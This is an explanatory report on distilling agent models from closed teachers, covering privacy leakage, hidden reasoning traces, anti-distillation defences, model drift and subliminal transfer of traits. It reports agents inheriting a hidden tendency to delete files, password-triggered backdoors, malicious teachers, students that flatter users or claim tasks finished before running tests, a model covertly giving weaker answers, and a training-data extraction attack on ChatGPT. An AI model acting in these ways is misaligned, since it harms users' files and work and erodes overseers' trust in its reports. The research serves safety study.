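A student model can retain personal data in its weights after the training transcripts are deleted. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from it is insignificant. Deleting the transcripts is therefore not enough to make the model anonymous.

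### What the student stores

Developers usually exclude observations from the training loss and can exclude users' messages too, so a student model learns a name mainly when the teacher repeats it in its own output.

Suppose a teacher model handling an insurance claim opens a page that includes Maria Keller's name, address and diagnosis. If the teacher then approves the claim by its number, the text that the student learns to produce contains none of these details. But if the teacher writes "I should email Maria Keller about her diagnosis", that text contains her name and a reference to her illness.

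Even then, the student may not need to store the name, because it has just appeared in the history and a competent language model can copy it. If the student already gives each token of the name a probability of 0.95, each adds only about 0.05 to the loss, and training changes the weights very little. But if the teacher writes a telephone number that appears nowhere in the history, the student has nothing to copy. A token with a probability of 0.001 adds about 6.9 to the loss, and repeated training can reduce this only by storing the number in the weights. Details from the teacher's own training data may therefore carry more risk per mention than details it reads in the files.

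Reasoning traces make exposure of personal data more likely. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green et al., 2025) found that the traces of models working as personal agents often contained sensitive user data, and that longer traces contained more of it. Developers have good reason to keep the traces, because Ishmam and Marino's student model did far better when it learned from the teacher's reasoning as well as its actions. Developers could remove only the personal details, but some steps might then be hard to follow.

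Leaving observations out of the loss doesn't guarantee privacy. The student can still learn to connect an unusual detail in the input with the action that followed. The exclusion is also only a setting in the training code, and if the developer forgets to turn it on, the student is trained to reproduce the customer records in the set.

### How a teacher comes to repeat its training data

A language model learns by raising the probability of the text it trains on. For most text it does this by learning general patterns, but no general pattern predicts a telephone number. If the number occurs often enough in the training data, the model can lower its loss by storing the number itself, which researchers call memorisation. If the model is later given text similar to what came before the number, it may produce the number.

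Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models generated a sequence about 1,000 times as often when it appeared ten times in the training data as when it appeared once. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation also increases with model size and with the length of the prompt taken from the original text. Teacher models are usually large, and agents send them long prompts.

Commercial models also memorise training data. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. For about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, and about 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information.

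No developer would set that as a training task, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary trajectories. In a 2024 study that comes closer to them, Michael Aerni and colleagues gave chat models harmless tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, and found that up to 15% of the output overlapped with snippets of text on the internet. Much of this would be stock phrases and standard code rather than anyone's personal data. But a teacher model writing code could begin a file with a well-known licence notice that includes a programmer's name and email address.

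### Training data recovered through distillation

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the data from a model's later training, which teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems, can be recovered from what it writes. To check their results, they needed models whose training data was public, including OLMo 2, whose supervised fine-tuning set has 939,000 examples.

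They gave the version with 13 billion weights only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and the model wrote both the message and an answer. They generated a million such samples and looked for the closest match to each in the training set.

They compared the texts by meaning, using a separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. They found at least ten times as much memorisation this way as by comparing characters. One generated maths question matched a training question except for its four wrong answer options and some of the surrounding text. It scored 0.986 out of 1 for meaning but only about 0.70 by characters, below the usual cutoff of 0.9.

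Barbero and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 on about 930,000 generated samples, after some filtering, and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on the real data. The model trained on generated samples scored higher on grade-school maths (78.5% against 73.8%) and about the same on a broad test of knowledge (60.5% against 61.2%). It was weaker on harder maths (17.1% against 20.8%) and much weaker at following precise instructions (50.3% against 66.2%). They got comparable results on four maths tests with data from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for correct answers.

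The paper concludes that distillation is partly an indirect way of training on the teacher's original data. This is convincing for the paper's set-up, but a closed teacher working as an agent differs in two ways. Its provider normally controls the markers around a user's message, so the technique doesn't carry over directly. The developer also supplies the tasks, which leaves the teacher less room to produce examples from its own training data.

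Their measure also suits trade secrets better than privacy. A maths question with different numbers is almost as useful for training as the original, but a telephone number with different digits no longer identifies the same person. The results show that a student can inherit the substance of a teacher's training set, but not how often it would inherit a particular person's details.

### Does distillation leak more or less?

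Researchers measure leakage from a student model in two main ways. To test for memorisation, they give the model the start of a training text and check whether it continues with the exact original. To test for membership, they try to tell whether a particular record was in the training set, often by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. Membership can be sensitive even if the model never reproduces the record. If a clinic trained a model only on HIV patients, knowing that someone's record was in the training set would reveal that they have HIV.

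A student model can reveal private records from its teacher's training data even if it never saw them. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski et al., 2023) found that distillation alone gives only limited privacy, because a private record can change how the teacher responds to other inputs, and the student learns those responses. The paper's attacks could therefore succeed even when nobody had queried the teacher with the private record during distillation. They worked best when the student's training data resembled the teacher's.

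Ziqi Zhang, Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) extended the question to language models in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*. They tested six distillation methods on seven kinds of language task, with teachers from the GPT-2, Llama 2 and OPT families and students of various sizes. Every method passed on some membership risk and some memorization risk, though the amount varied. The methods often ranked differently on the two risks, so a developer who tests for only one may choose the wrong method.

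Jaydeep Borkar and colleagues reached a more encouraging result in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026). They compared distilled students with ordinarily fine-tuned models, using the Pythia, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families and three large text collections. Distillation reduced memorisation by more than half. Over 95% of what the students did memorise came from texts that are easy to memorise in general, and the researchers could predict these beforehand, partly from how well the texts compress. A developer who has the training texts could remove the easily memorised ones before distillation, but only the provider of a closed teacher has its training texts.

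These findings are compatible because they compare distillation with different alternatives. A hospital that would otherwise train a small model directly on its patients' records may reduce leakage by distilling instead. For someone whose data is only in the teacher's training set, distillation can only add risk, because the alternative is a student that never learned from that teacher.

Borkar and colleagues also found that students trained on the teacher's text memorised about as much overall as students trained on its token probabilities, but picked up 2.7 times as many examples that only the teacher had memorised. Token probabilities show the student where the teacher was unsure, whereas in text a memorised sentence looks the same as a reasoned one. Closed teachers usually return only text, so their students get the riskier form of distillation. None of these experiments used agent trajectories,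 and the size of the effect there could be quite different.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A training method M, which includes some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if for every set of possible results S

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

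When ε is small, the model would have been much the same without the record, so nobody can learn much about the record from the model. At ε = 2, adding the record can make a result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from a very small allowance δ. At ε = 6.7, the factor is about 810, which is a weak formal guarantee, although actual attacks usually achieve far less than the bound permits.

In the standard method, the developer calculates the weight update for each training example and shrinks it if it exceeds a fixed size. They then sum the updates and add random noise before changing the weights. The size limit keeps an unusual record from changing the model much, and the noise hides the remaining effect.

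In an early version from 2017, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues split the private data among 250 teacher models, had them vote on the label for each new image, added noise to the vote counts, and trained a student model on the winning labels. Da Yu and colleagues later used differential privacy to fine-tune a language model, RoBERTa-Large, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights trained with differential privacy from the start. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, although the two also differ in other ways.

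| Experiment | ε | Score without differential privacy | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, handwritten digits | 2.04 | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| Papernot and colleagues, photographed house numbers | 8.19 | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| Yu and colleagues, relations between sentences | 6.7 | 90.2% | 87.8% |
| VaultGemma, trivia questions | 2.0 | 40% (Gemma 3) | 11% |

Protecting privacy reduced performance only a little when RoBERTa, which had already learned English from public text, had to learn a narrow skill. It reduced performance much more on trivia, where the model has to store individual facts. Google found no detectable memorisation in VaultGemma, but a method that stops a model from storing a rare telephone number will also stop it from storing other rare facts, such as one about a river.

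If a provider trained its teacher with differential privacy, every student would inherit the guarantee for the teacher's training data, because anything computed from a differentially private model keeps it. In 2024, James Flemings and Murali Annavaram used this property to train a student without adding more noise. They fine-tuned a teacher with differential privacy, had it write artificial text, and trained the student on that text. But a developer can't train someone else's closed model this way.

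The developer can apply the noise while training the student, which protects people who appear in the trajectories. Performance would probably drop by more than the 2.4 percentage points Yu and colleagues found, because they had nearly 400,000 training examples to ConAgents' 500 tasks, and noise does less harm when it is spread over many examples.

The developer also has to decide what counts as one record. If each trajectory is a record and a customer appears in ten, the guarantee for that customer weakens from ε = 2 to ε = 20, which is too weak to offer real protection. The developer can fix this by grouping each customer's trajectories into a single record. Grouping does not help if the teacher has memorised a programmer's email address and writes it into hundreds of unrelated files, because the address then appears in the student's training data too often for the noise to hide it.

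The developer can catch some of these cases more simply by searching the teacher's text for names, addresses and numbers that appear nowhere earlier in the same trajectory. The teacher either made these up or recalled them from its training data, and the student doesn't need them in either case. To check whether the student memorizes details that did come from the files, the developer can plant invented ones in a few trajectories before training and test whether the student reproduces them. If the student completes a made-up account number after seeing its first few digits, it has probably memorized some real ones too.

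## What a developer cannot inspect in a closed teacher

The provider of a closed teacher withholds the model's weights, its training data, most of its reasoning and usually its token probabilities. A developer could use each of these to check something different.

### What each missing part would reveal

A developer who had the teacher's weights could rerun it on exactly the same input and work out what led it to an odd action. They could also examine the numbers that pass between the model's layers, where researchers look for knowledge or intentions that don't show in the text. With a closed teacher, they can only send more requests and compare the answers. They can't reliably find out some things this way, such as which earlier model the provider built the teacher on, or whether the provider deliberately weakens some answers.

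Token probabilities would show how likely the teacher was to choose each action. Without them, the developer can estimate this by sending the same history repeatedly and counting the choices. If the teacher picks an action 60% of the time, a hundred repeats estimate that figure with a standard error of about five percentage points. Doing this for a run of 30 steps takes 3,000 paid requests, and an action with a probability of one in a thousand at a given step would probably still not appear in that step's hundred repeats.

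Without the training data, a developer can't tell whether the teacher solved a problem or remembered the solution. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) trained students to fix software faults and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, keeping the twelve projects that supply the test's problems out of the students' training tasks. Its closed teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, solved 88.2% of the test problems, but the correct fixes have been public for years and nobody outside OpenAI can check how many were in Luna's training data. A developer who picks a teacher by its score may therefore be choosing it partly for its memory, and students learn less about finding a fix from a teacher that recalls it.

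If developers could read a closed teacher's reasoning trace, it would help them separate good runs from lucky ones. When a coding agent opens the faulty file on its first try, it may have worked out the location from an error message or guessed, and the recorded action is the same in both cases. Even a trace isn't a complete account, because models sometimes act on things their reasoning never mentions. But O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that the trace often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and objects that customers pay for reasoning they can't read.

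### How providers withhold reasoning

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning traces. It cited competitive advantage and user experience. It also wanted to monitor the raw traces for signs of trouble, which works best if the company doesn't train the model to make its reasoning presentable.

Customers usually get a few sentences summarizing the trace instead. But an agent needs its earlier reasoning at the next step, or it has to work out its plan again. The provider could store the trace on its own servers, but that would conflict with zero data retention. OpenAI's service can therefore return the trace in encrypted form. The harness saves the encrypted block, which the developer cannot read, and sends it back with the next request for OpenAI to decrypt on its own machines.

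Providers now justify this secrecy mainly as a defence against distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, counts training on reasoning traces among the most urgent forms of the practice. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes protected reasoning as the internal record a model uses to work through a task. OpenAI argues that extracting this record can reveal information missing from the final answer and help others reproduce the model's abilities.

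Anthropic and OpenAI have both compared students trained on a teacher's exact reasoning with students trained on summaries of it. In Anthropic's test, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese business report. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, treats protecting exact traces as a matter of cyber safety. O’Shei reports that students in OpenAI's tests learned coding and defensive security work better from exact traces than from summaries.

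The safety argument has some force, since a developer can copy an ability without copying the safeguards around it. It also coincides with the providers' commercial interest. 71.8% is a strong score for a coding agent, so summaries evidently leave out only part of what a student can learn.

OpenAI's September post described an organised attempt to get at the hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026) gives the timeline in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, which is hard to notice in any single account. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users. The company says nobody broke its encryption or gained direct access to stored conversations.

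OpenAI blamed people working on behalf of Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. It offered no technical evidence for this and told the news site CyberScoop that it would not share more for security reasons. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, but Johnson's article contains no reply. OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened sign-up, expanded its monitoring and fixed the fault. It also shared information with the Frontier Model Forum because it believed other companies' models had the same weakness.

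Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the same range as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The range is wide, since distillers would still get roughly 10,000 to 100,000 of every million tokens they used to extract.

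Anthropic calls the evidence early. The company can count only the extraction it detects, so the figure would overstate the reduction if a campaign went unnoticed. In the post's summary line, Anthropic makes the broader claim that it has reduced "the rate of distillation by more than 90%". A fall in extracted reasoning doesn't establish that, because a developer can still train a student model on answers and actions.

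Anthropic now restricts how newer customers can edit the history of a conversation and limits which models and organisations can reuse a trace. Classifiers block requests that look like attempts to extract reasoning, and accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits. 许 adds that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts and turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. In OpenAI's own tests, testers extracted earlier reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, although these figures cover only the attacks the testers thought of.

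These measures also affect honest developers. A few have to rewrite their integrations with Claude. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, if the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. A developer who sends 60,000 legitimate requests, as in the earlier example of 2,000 runs, could have up to 60 of them blocked at that rate and would pay for each.

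Editing an earlier message makes OpenAI's service drop the reasoning that came after it. Some harnesses shorten old tool results to save money, or remove personal data from them. These edits may leave the teacher without its earlier plan, which could make the trajectories worse.

### What a student loses without the reasoning

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) open *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* with the strong claim that hidden reasoning "breaks standard distillation pipelines". To measure how much is lost when the reasoning is hidden, they needed a teacher whose reasoning they could read and then leave out. They chose DeepSeek V3.1, an open-weight model, and used it to teach student models to plan trips and serve customers of an online shop.

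Kopiczko and colleagues concluded that a developer can leave the teacher's reasoning out of the training data. (The CoT in their title stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace.) Their students already reasoned well about single questions but did badly on long tasks. In each training example, the space reserved for reasoning was empty, and the student learned only the teacher's action. When the student later worked alone, it filled that space with its own reasoning. To keep the student close to its original behavior, they mixed in some answers it had given before training and penalized changes to the probabilities it assigned them. They tested the students on SWE-bench Verified and on AppWorld, a simulation in which an agent operates everyday applications for a user.

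Both groups trained the same students by imitation, with and without the teacher's reasoning. The table gives the percentage of test tasks each student completed. The teacher was DeepSeek V3.1 for the first six rows and the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B for the rest.

| Test | Student | Before training | Actions only | Actions and full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.0 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
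| Trip planning | Qwen3-4B | 17.6 | 20.8 | 21.1 |
| Trip planning | Qwen3-8B | 23.6 | 29.8 | 26.0 |
| Online shop | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 15.2 |
| Online shop | Qwen3-4B | 5.0 | 15.2 | 12.4 |
| Online shop | Qwen3-8B | 3.4 | 12.8 | 16.5 |
| AppWorld | Qwen3-4B | 7.3 | 17.9 | 29.2 |
| AppWorld | Qwen3-32B | 11.5 | 25.4 | 27.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-4B | 2.7 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 | 14.3 | 21.1 |

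Full reasoning was better in seven of the ten cases, but by more than five points in only three. "Breaks" is a fair word for the Llama student in the online shop, which learned almost nothing from actions alone, but not for the two Qwen students in the same experiments, which sometimes did better without the reasoning. The reasoning helped more consistently when Penaloza and colleagues added reinforcement learning after imitation. All four Qwen results were then 1.0 to 5.7 points higher with it.

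Their remedy, π-Distill, turns the teacher's actions into a hint. One model plays two roles during training. With the hint in its prompt, it attempts the task and earns a reward if it succeeds. Without the hint, it learns from those attempts. Training maximises

J = α · J_hint + (1 − α) · J_no hint

where each J is the expected reward minus a penalty for letting the two roles grow apart, and α sets the balance between them. Because both roles use the same weights, the model can carry what it learns with the hint over to working without it. It writes its own reasoning throughout, so it has no need of the teacher's.

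With the Qwen3-8B student, π-Distill scored 40.7% to 44.1% on trip planning, depending on α, and 29.7% to 31.1% in the shop. The standard method, imitation of full reasoning followed by reinforcement learning, scored 32.3% on trip planning and 29.1% in the shop. So the developer can make up for the missing reasoning, but the training process is more complicated and needs an environment in which the student can practise.

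A simpler remedy in *CoT-Proxy* is to put a short summary of the teacher's reasoning after the empty space. On AppWorld, the summaries averaged 26 tokens, compared with 124 for the full reasoning. They raised the smaller student's score from 17.9% to 34.5%, above the 29.2% it reached with full reasoning. Students trained with summaries had the highest average in all four settings, but their lead over students trained with full reasoning was statistically significant in only one.

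Kopiczko and colleagues also tried the method on a real closed teacher, GPT-5.6 Luna, using the summaries that OpenAI's service returns. On AppWorld, the 4-billion-weight student reached 35.1% and the 32-billion-weight student 44.4% when trained on Luna's actions alone. Adding the summaries raised these scores to 48.2% and 59.1%. Even with actions alone, both students scored higher than they had when trained on the open teacher's full reasoning, with 270 trajectories in each case. Luna completed 89.3% of the test tasks, and the open teacher completed 60.7%. A developer may therefore do better with a strong teacher that hides its reasoning than with a weaker one that shows it.

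This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that summaries make worse training material than full traces. The position of the summary may explain the difference. When Kopiczko and colleagues put the summary in the space meant for reasoning, the smaller student's score with the open teacher dropped from 34.5% to 23.4%, below its score with full reasoning. If Anthropic's students also learned from summaries placed there, the two results would agree.

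This sensitivity is a reason to be cautious about training on actions alone. Keeping the teacher's visible comments around each action cut the smaller student's score to 4.6%, below its score before training. Ishmam and Marino's web agent also learned far less from actions alone. If a provider returns no summary, the developer can have another model explain each action afterwards. In Kopiczko and colleagues' test, these explanations recovered about two thirds of the gain from summaries.

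Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Proprietary to Open-Source*, studied the text that developers can see from closed teachers. Their students, Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. As in π-Distill, a version of the student that saw a hint guided the version that did not. When the hint was a raw trajectory from Claude Opus 4.6, the students averaged 30.1% and 37.3% respectively on seven tests, slightly below the 30.5% and 38.3% from a comparable method with no closed teacher.

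They then had several Claude agents work on each question, and turned the result into a fixed form listing the question type, a plan and the facts found. With these forms as hints, the students reached 39.4% and 44.4%. The best method without a closed teacher reached 37.6% and 43.0%, so using Claude added less than two points to each score. Producing the forms with a cheaper teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost about $1,454.

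Liu and colleagues didn't compare training with and without hidden reasoning, so their result concerns the format of the teacher's material. It doesn't contradict the other two papers, which disagree with each other mainly in wording. Hiding the reasoning slows distillation but doesn't prevent it. Simple imitation becomes less reliable, especially for some student models, but a developer with a good training recipe can recover much or all of the loss.

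### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Students also pick up habits unrelated to the task, some of which are easy to see. The small AppWorld student trained on full reasoning began 85% of its early reasoning blocks with the teacher's usual phrase, "The user wants". It had never done so before training, and the version trained only on actions kept its old wording.

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can pick up a teacher's preference from training data that never mentions it. They instructed a model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls, then gave it a few numbers and asked it to continue the sequence. A program discarded every reply that wasn't a short list of whole numbers from 0 to 999 in an approved format, so no words remained. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these replies and asked it, in many different phrasings,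 for its favourite animal. It named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

Worse traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues took a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code, had it produce numbers in the same way, and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. The student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to almost 10% of ordinary open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

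Their explanation rests on the fact that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Call these θ₀, and suppose that training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. For an input x, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change when its weights change slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·Δ_T. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, with step size η, its weights move by

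Δ_S ≈ η · Jᵀ J Δ_T

To see whether it has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

Δ_T · Δ_S ≈ η · ‖J Δ_T‖²

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it can't be negative. To this approximation, imitating the teacher therefore never moves the student away from it on any input, whether numbers or essays on owls. If the student started from different weights, its J would be different and the argument would fail.

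The proof covers a single small training step on the teacher's exact outputs, whereas real students train for thousands of steps on sampled text. In the owl experiment, the teacher's preference also came from an instruction rather than from changed weights, so the theorem supports the explanation but does not fully account for the result.

Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced much of the signal in the text to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. When they left those tokens out of the loss, most of the transfer disappeared. Rewording the prompts often stopped it too, which suggests that the effect is fragile. But to find these tokens, a developer needs the teacher's probabilities and another version of the teacher with a different preference, and a closed provider normally offers neither.

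### A student from another family

Cloud and colleagues also tested pairs of different models. A preference in GPT-4.1 nano did not pass to Qwen2.5-7B through the numbers GPT-4.1 nano generated, and most other mixed pairs showed no reliable transfer. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which an OpenAI developer said began from the same weights. Work in 2026 with OLMo and Qwen models also found no transfer between the two families.

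Two other papers from 2026 show that a teacher can pass a hidden trait to a student that doesn't share its starting weights. In one, *Phantom Transfer*, Andrew Draganov and colleagues used teachers with a hidden bias in favor of some subject to answer ordinary requests in prose. They removed answers that revealed the bias, but students trained on the rest still acquired it, including students from other model families. This happened even when a different model paraphrased every answer.

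In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues trained students without having a teacher write any data. They used an existing collection of answer pairs, each with one answer marked as better. For each pair, they calculated how much an instruction, such as one to love a particular animal, would increase a model's preference for the better answer. They then trained students only on the pairs with the largest increase, without giving them the instruction. The students behaved as if they had received it, and the same selection worked on models with different architectures.

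These findings probably reflect two different ways a trait can pass from teacher to student. A list of numbers can carry a trait only through quirks of particular weights, so the trait passes only to a close relative of the teacher. Prose also reflects associations between ideas, and models from different companies learn similar associations because they train on similar text. Someone who admires a country may write a little differently about trains or cooking, and a filter that searches for the country's name will miss the difference. If this explanation is right, the negative result for OLMo and Qwen applies only to the kind of data and trait tested, not to everything a teacher writes.

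Agent trajectories contain both kinds of material. Jacob Dang and colleagues tested these trajectories directly in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026). They made a teacher agent that tended to delete files, recorded it on tasks that seemed safe, and removed every trajectory that explicitly mentioned deletion. A student of the same kind as the teacher then chose deletion in 100% of the test cases, compared with 5% for the baseline. In a second experiment, with ordinary shell commands, the teacher favoured one command for changing access to files over others that would also work. Its students tried that command first in 30% to 55% of cases, compared with 0% to 10% for the baseline.

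Filtering trajectories by keyword is a weaker test than Cloud and colleagues' use of bare numbers. The remaining trajectories might still have shown a general preference for drastic or simple solutions, which the student could have learned in the normal way. How the student learned the behaviour hardly matters to a developer, since it deletes files in either case.

Hiding the teacher's reasoning offers little protection. James Chua and colleagues fine-tuned reasoning models on narrowly harmful material with reasoning switched off. When they switched reasoning back on, the models misbehaved broadly. Kopiczko and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for their own method, which uses the same kind of transfer to teach something useful.

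A developer who trains a Qwen student on a GPT or Claude teacher is therefore fairly safe from the owl effect in its original form. They can't be certain, because some companies build commercial models on open-weight ones and don't always say which, so the teacher might share its starting weights with the student. A teacher from a different family can also still pass on traits through prose, as well as habits the student can copy, such as flattering users or declaring a task finished before running the tests.

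### What filters and tests can catch

Filtering works on traits that appear in the text. A developer can remove trajectories in which the teacher deletes a backup, insults someone or refers to itself by name. But a developer can't filter for a trait that nobody has thought of, and the number sequences contained nothing to filter out. When Cloud and colleagues asked language models to spot the hidden preference in the filtered data, the models couldn't do so reliably.

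Behavioural tests do better because the trait has to appear in the student's behaviour eventually. A question about animals was enough to expose the preference for owls, but Cloud and colleagues knew what to ask and could compare the student with one trained on numbers from a normal teacher. A developer with a closed teacher has no version of it without the trait. They can still run the student on the same broad set of tasks before and after distillation and investigate every change that the training wasn't meant to cause. Training a second student on the same tasks with a different company's teacher would help to show whether a new habit comes from the teacher or the tasks.

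The tests also have to give an agent the chance to misbehave. A student with a tendency to delete files will pass any number of quizzes, and may delete files only when a disk is full and it has permission to clear it. Rare behaviour takes many runs to detect. If a student does something harmful in one run out of 200, there is a 22% chance that 300 test runs will miss it, and it takes about 600 to reduce that chance to 5%. These odds assume that the test resembles real use. Draganov and colleagues also planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular password, and a developer who doesn't know the password could run the student for months without seeing it.

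## Teachers that change without notice

Recording a few thousand trajectories can take days or weeks. A developer who can't inspect the teacher can't tell whether the same model answered throughout. The provider may update the model without changing its name, send some requests to another model, run the model more cheaply, or apply a safeguard that changes the answers.

### What a model's name guarantees

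Some model names are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer model. According to a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, the company typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-5.6 as an alias for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an alias moves while a developer is recording the teacher's outputs, the student learns from two teachers whose behavior may conflict. Another team that runs the same script a year later may get a third teacher, or none if the provider has withdrawn the model. If that team's results differ, it can't tell whether the method or the teacher is responsible.

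In the best-known study of such drift, from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared GPT-4's March and June versions. They found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of code answers that ran as returned fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. That is a change of style rather than ability, but it could still break a harness that expects bare code. As Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), the two versions were openly different, so the study does not show that OpenAI changed a fixed version.

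Developers can now usually request a pinned version. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* never to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, the promise also covers IDs without a date, which many people mistake for aliases. It does not cover the infrastructure around the model, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. Anthropic says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a pinned model starts to behave differently.

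OpenAI describes its pinned versions, called snapshots, as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent. Its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists only one snapshot, with no date in its name. In a *Feature Request* on OpenAI's forum, a researcher asked for dated versions of GPT-5 so that published results would stay repeatable. The researcher didn't mind if the built-in instructions were secret, as long as they stayed the same.

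### Routing and cheaper serving

Claude Fable 5 shows how routing can mix two teachers in one trajectory. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect requests about certain subjects, such as hacking, and routes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 gives results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks that the company ran five times each. In 20.9% of these 445 runs, a request triggered a safeguard and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for the same model without these safeguards and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. Yet Anthropic's launch post reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, so an average over all customers can be a poor guide to the fallback rate for one kind of work.

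Developers can at least detect this switch from Fable to Opus. Anthropic's developer service blocks a flagged request by default and returns a reason. If the developer has opted in to automatic fallback, the response includes a record of the switch. A harness that saves only the text loses this record, and the student is trained on Opus's actions as if they were Fable's. Saving the record lets the developer remove the mixed runs, but the student then trains on fewer tasks of the kind that trigger the classifier.

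A provider can also save money by quantising a model, or storing its weights with fewer digits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) counts this as a form of undisclosed substitution, along with sending a random share of requests to a cheaper model. In trajectories, the effect would look like chance, with a few more mistyped commands and missed details. A researcher comparing two training recipes could mistake it for a difference between the recipes.

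Quality can also fall by accident. In 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks before Anthropic identified them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a reason for outside monitoring. In its account of the bugs, Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand. It also said that once a request had gone to a wrongly configured server, its follow-ups were likely to go there too. An agent's run could therefore be poor throughout while the next run was fine.

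### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic published a 319-page system card with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On page 13, the company announced limits on help with "frontier LLM development", such as building software to train a large model across many machines or designing AI chips. Users would get no notice of these limits. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced.

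Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction) or applying a small set of extra weights. It estimated that these limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Under the hidden limits, Fable 5 itself gave the weaker answers. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026) wrongly say that it quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model. The limits also didn't concern distillation, which is easy to confuse with the restricted work because both can help a competitor. Fable 5 openly handed suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8 from the first day, as Axios' *Anthropic releases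 Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported.

Anthropic's main reason for the limits was that Fable 5 could speed up other companies' work on equally dangerous systems, perhaps without similar safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical limit would stop the people most willing to break those terms. It later added that the limits would serve national security by keeping Claude from helping foreign adversaries optimise their own AI chips.

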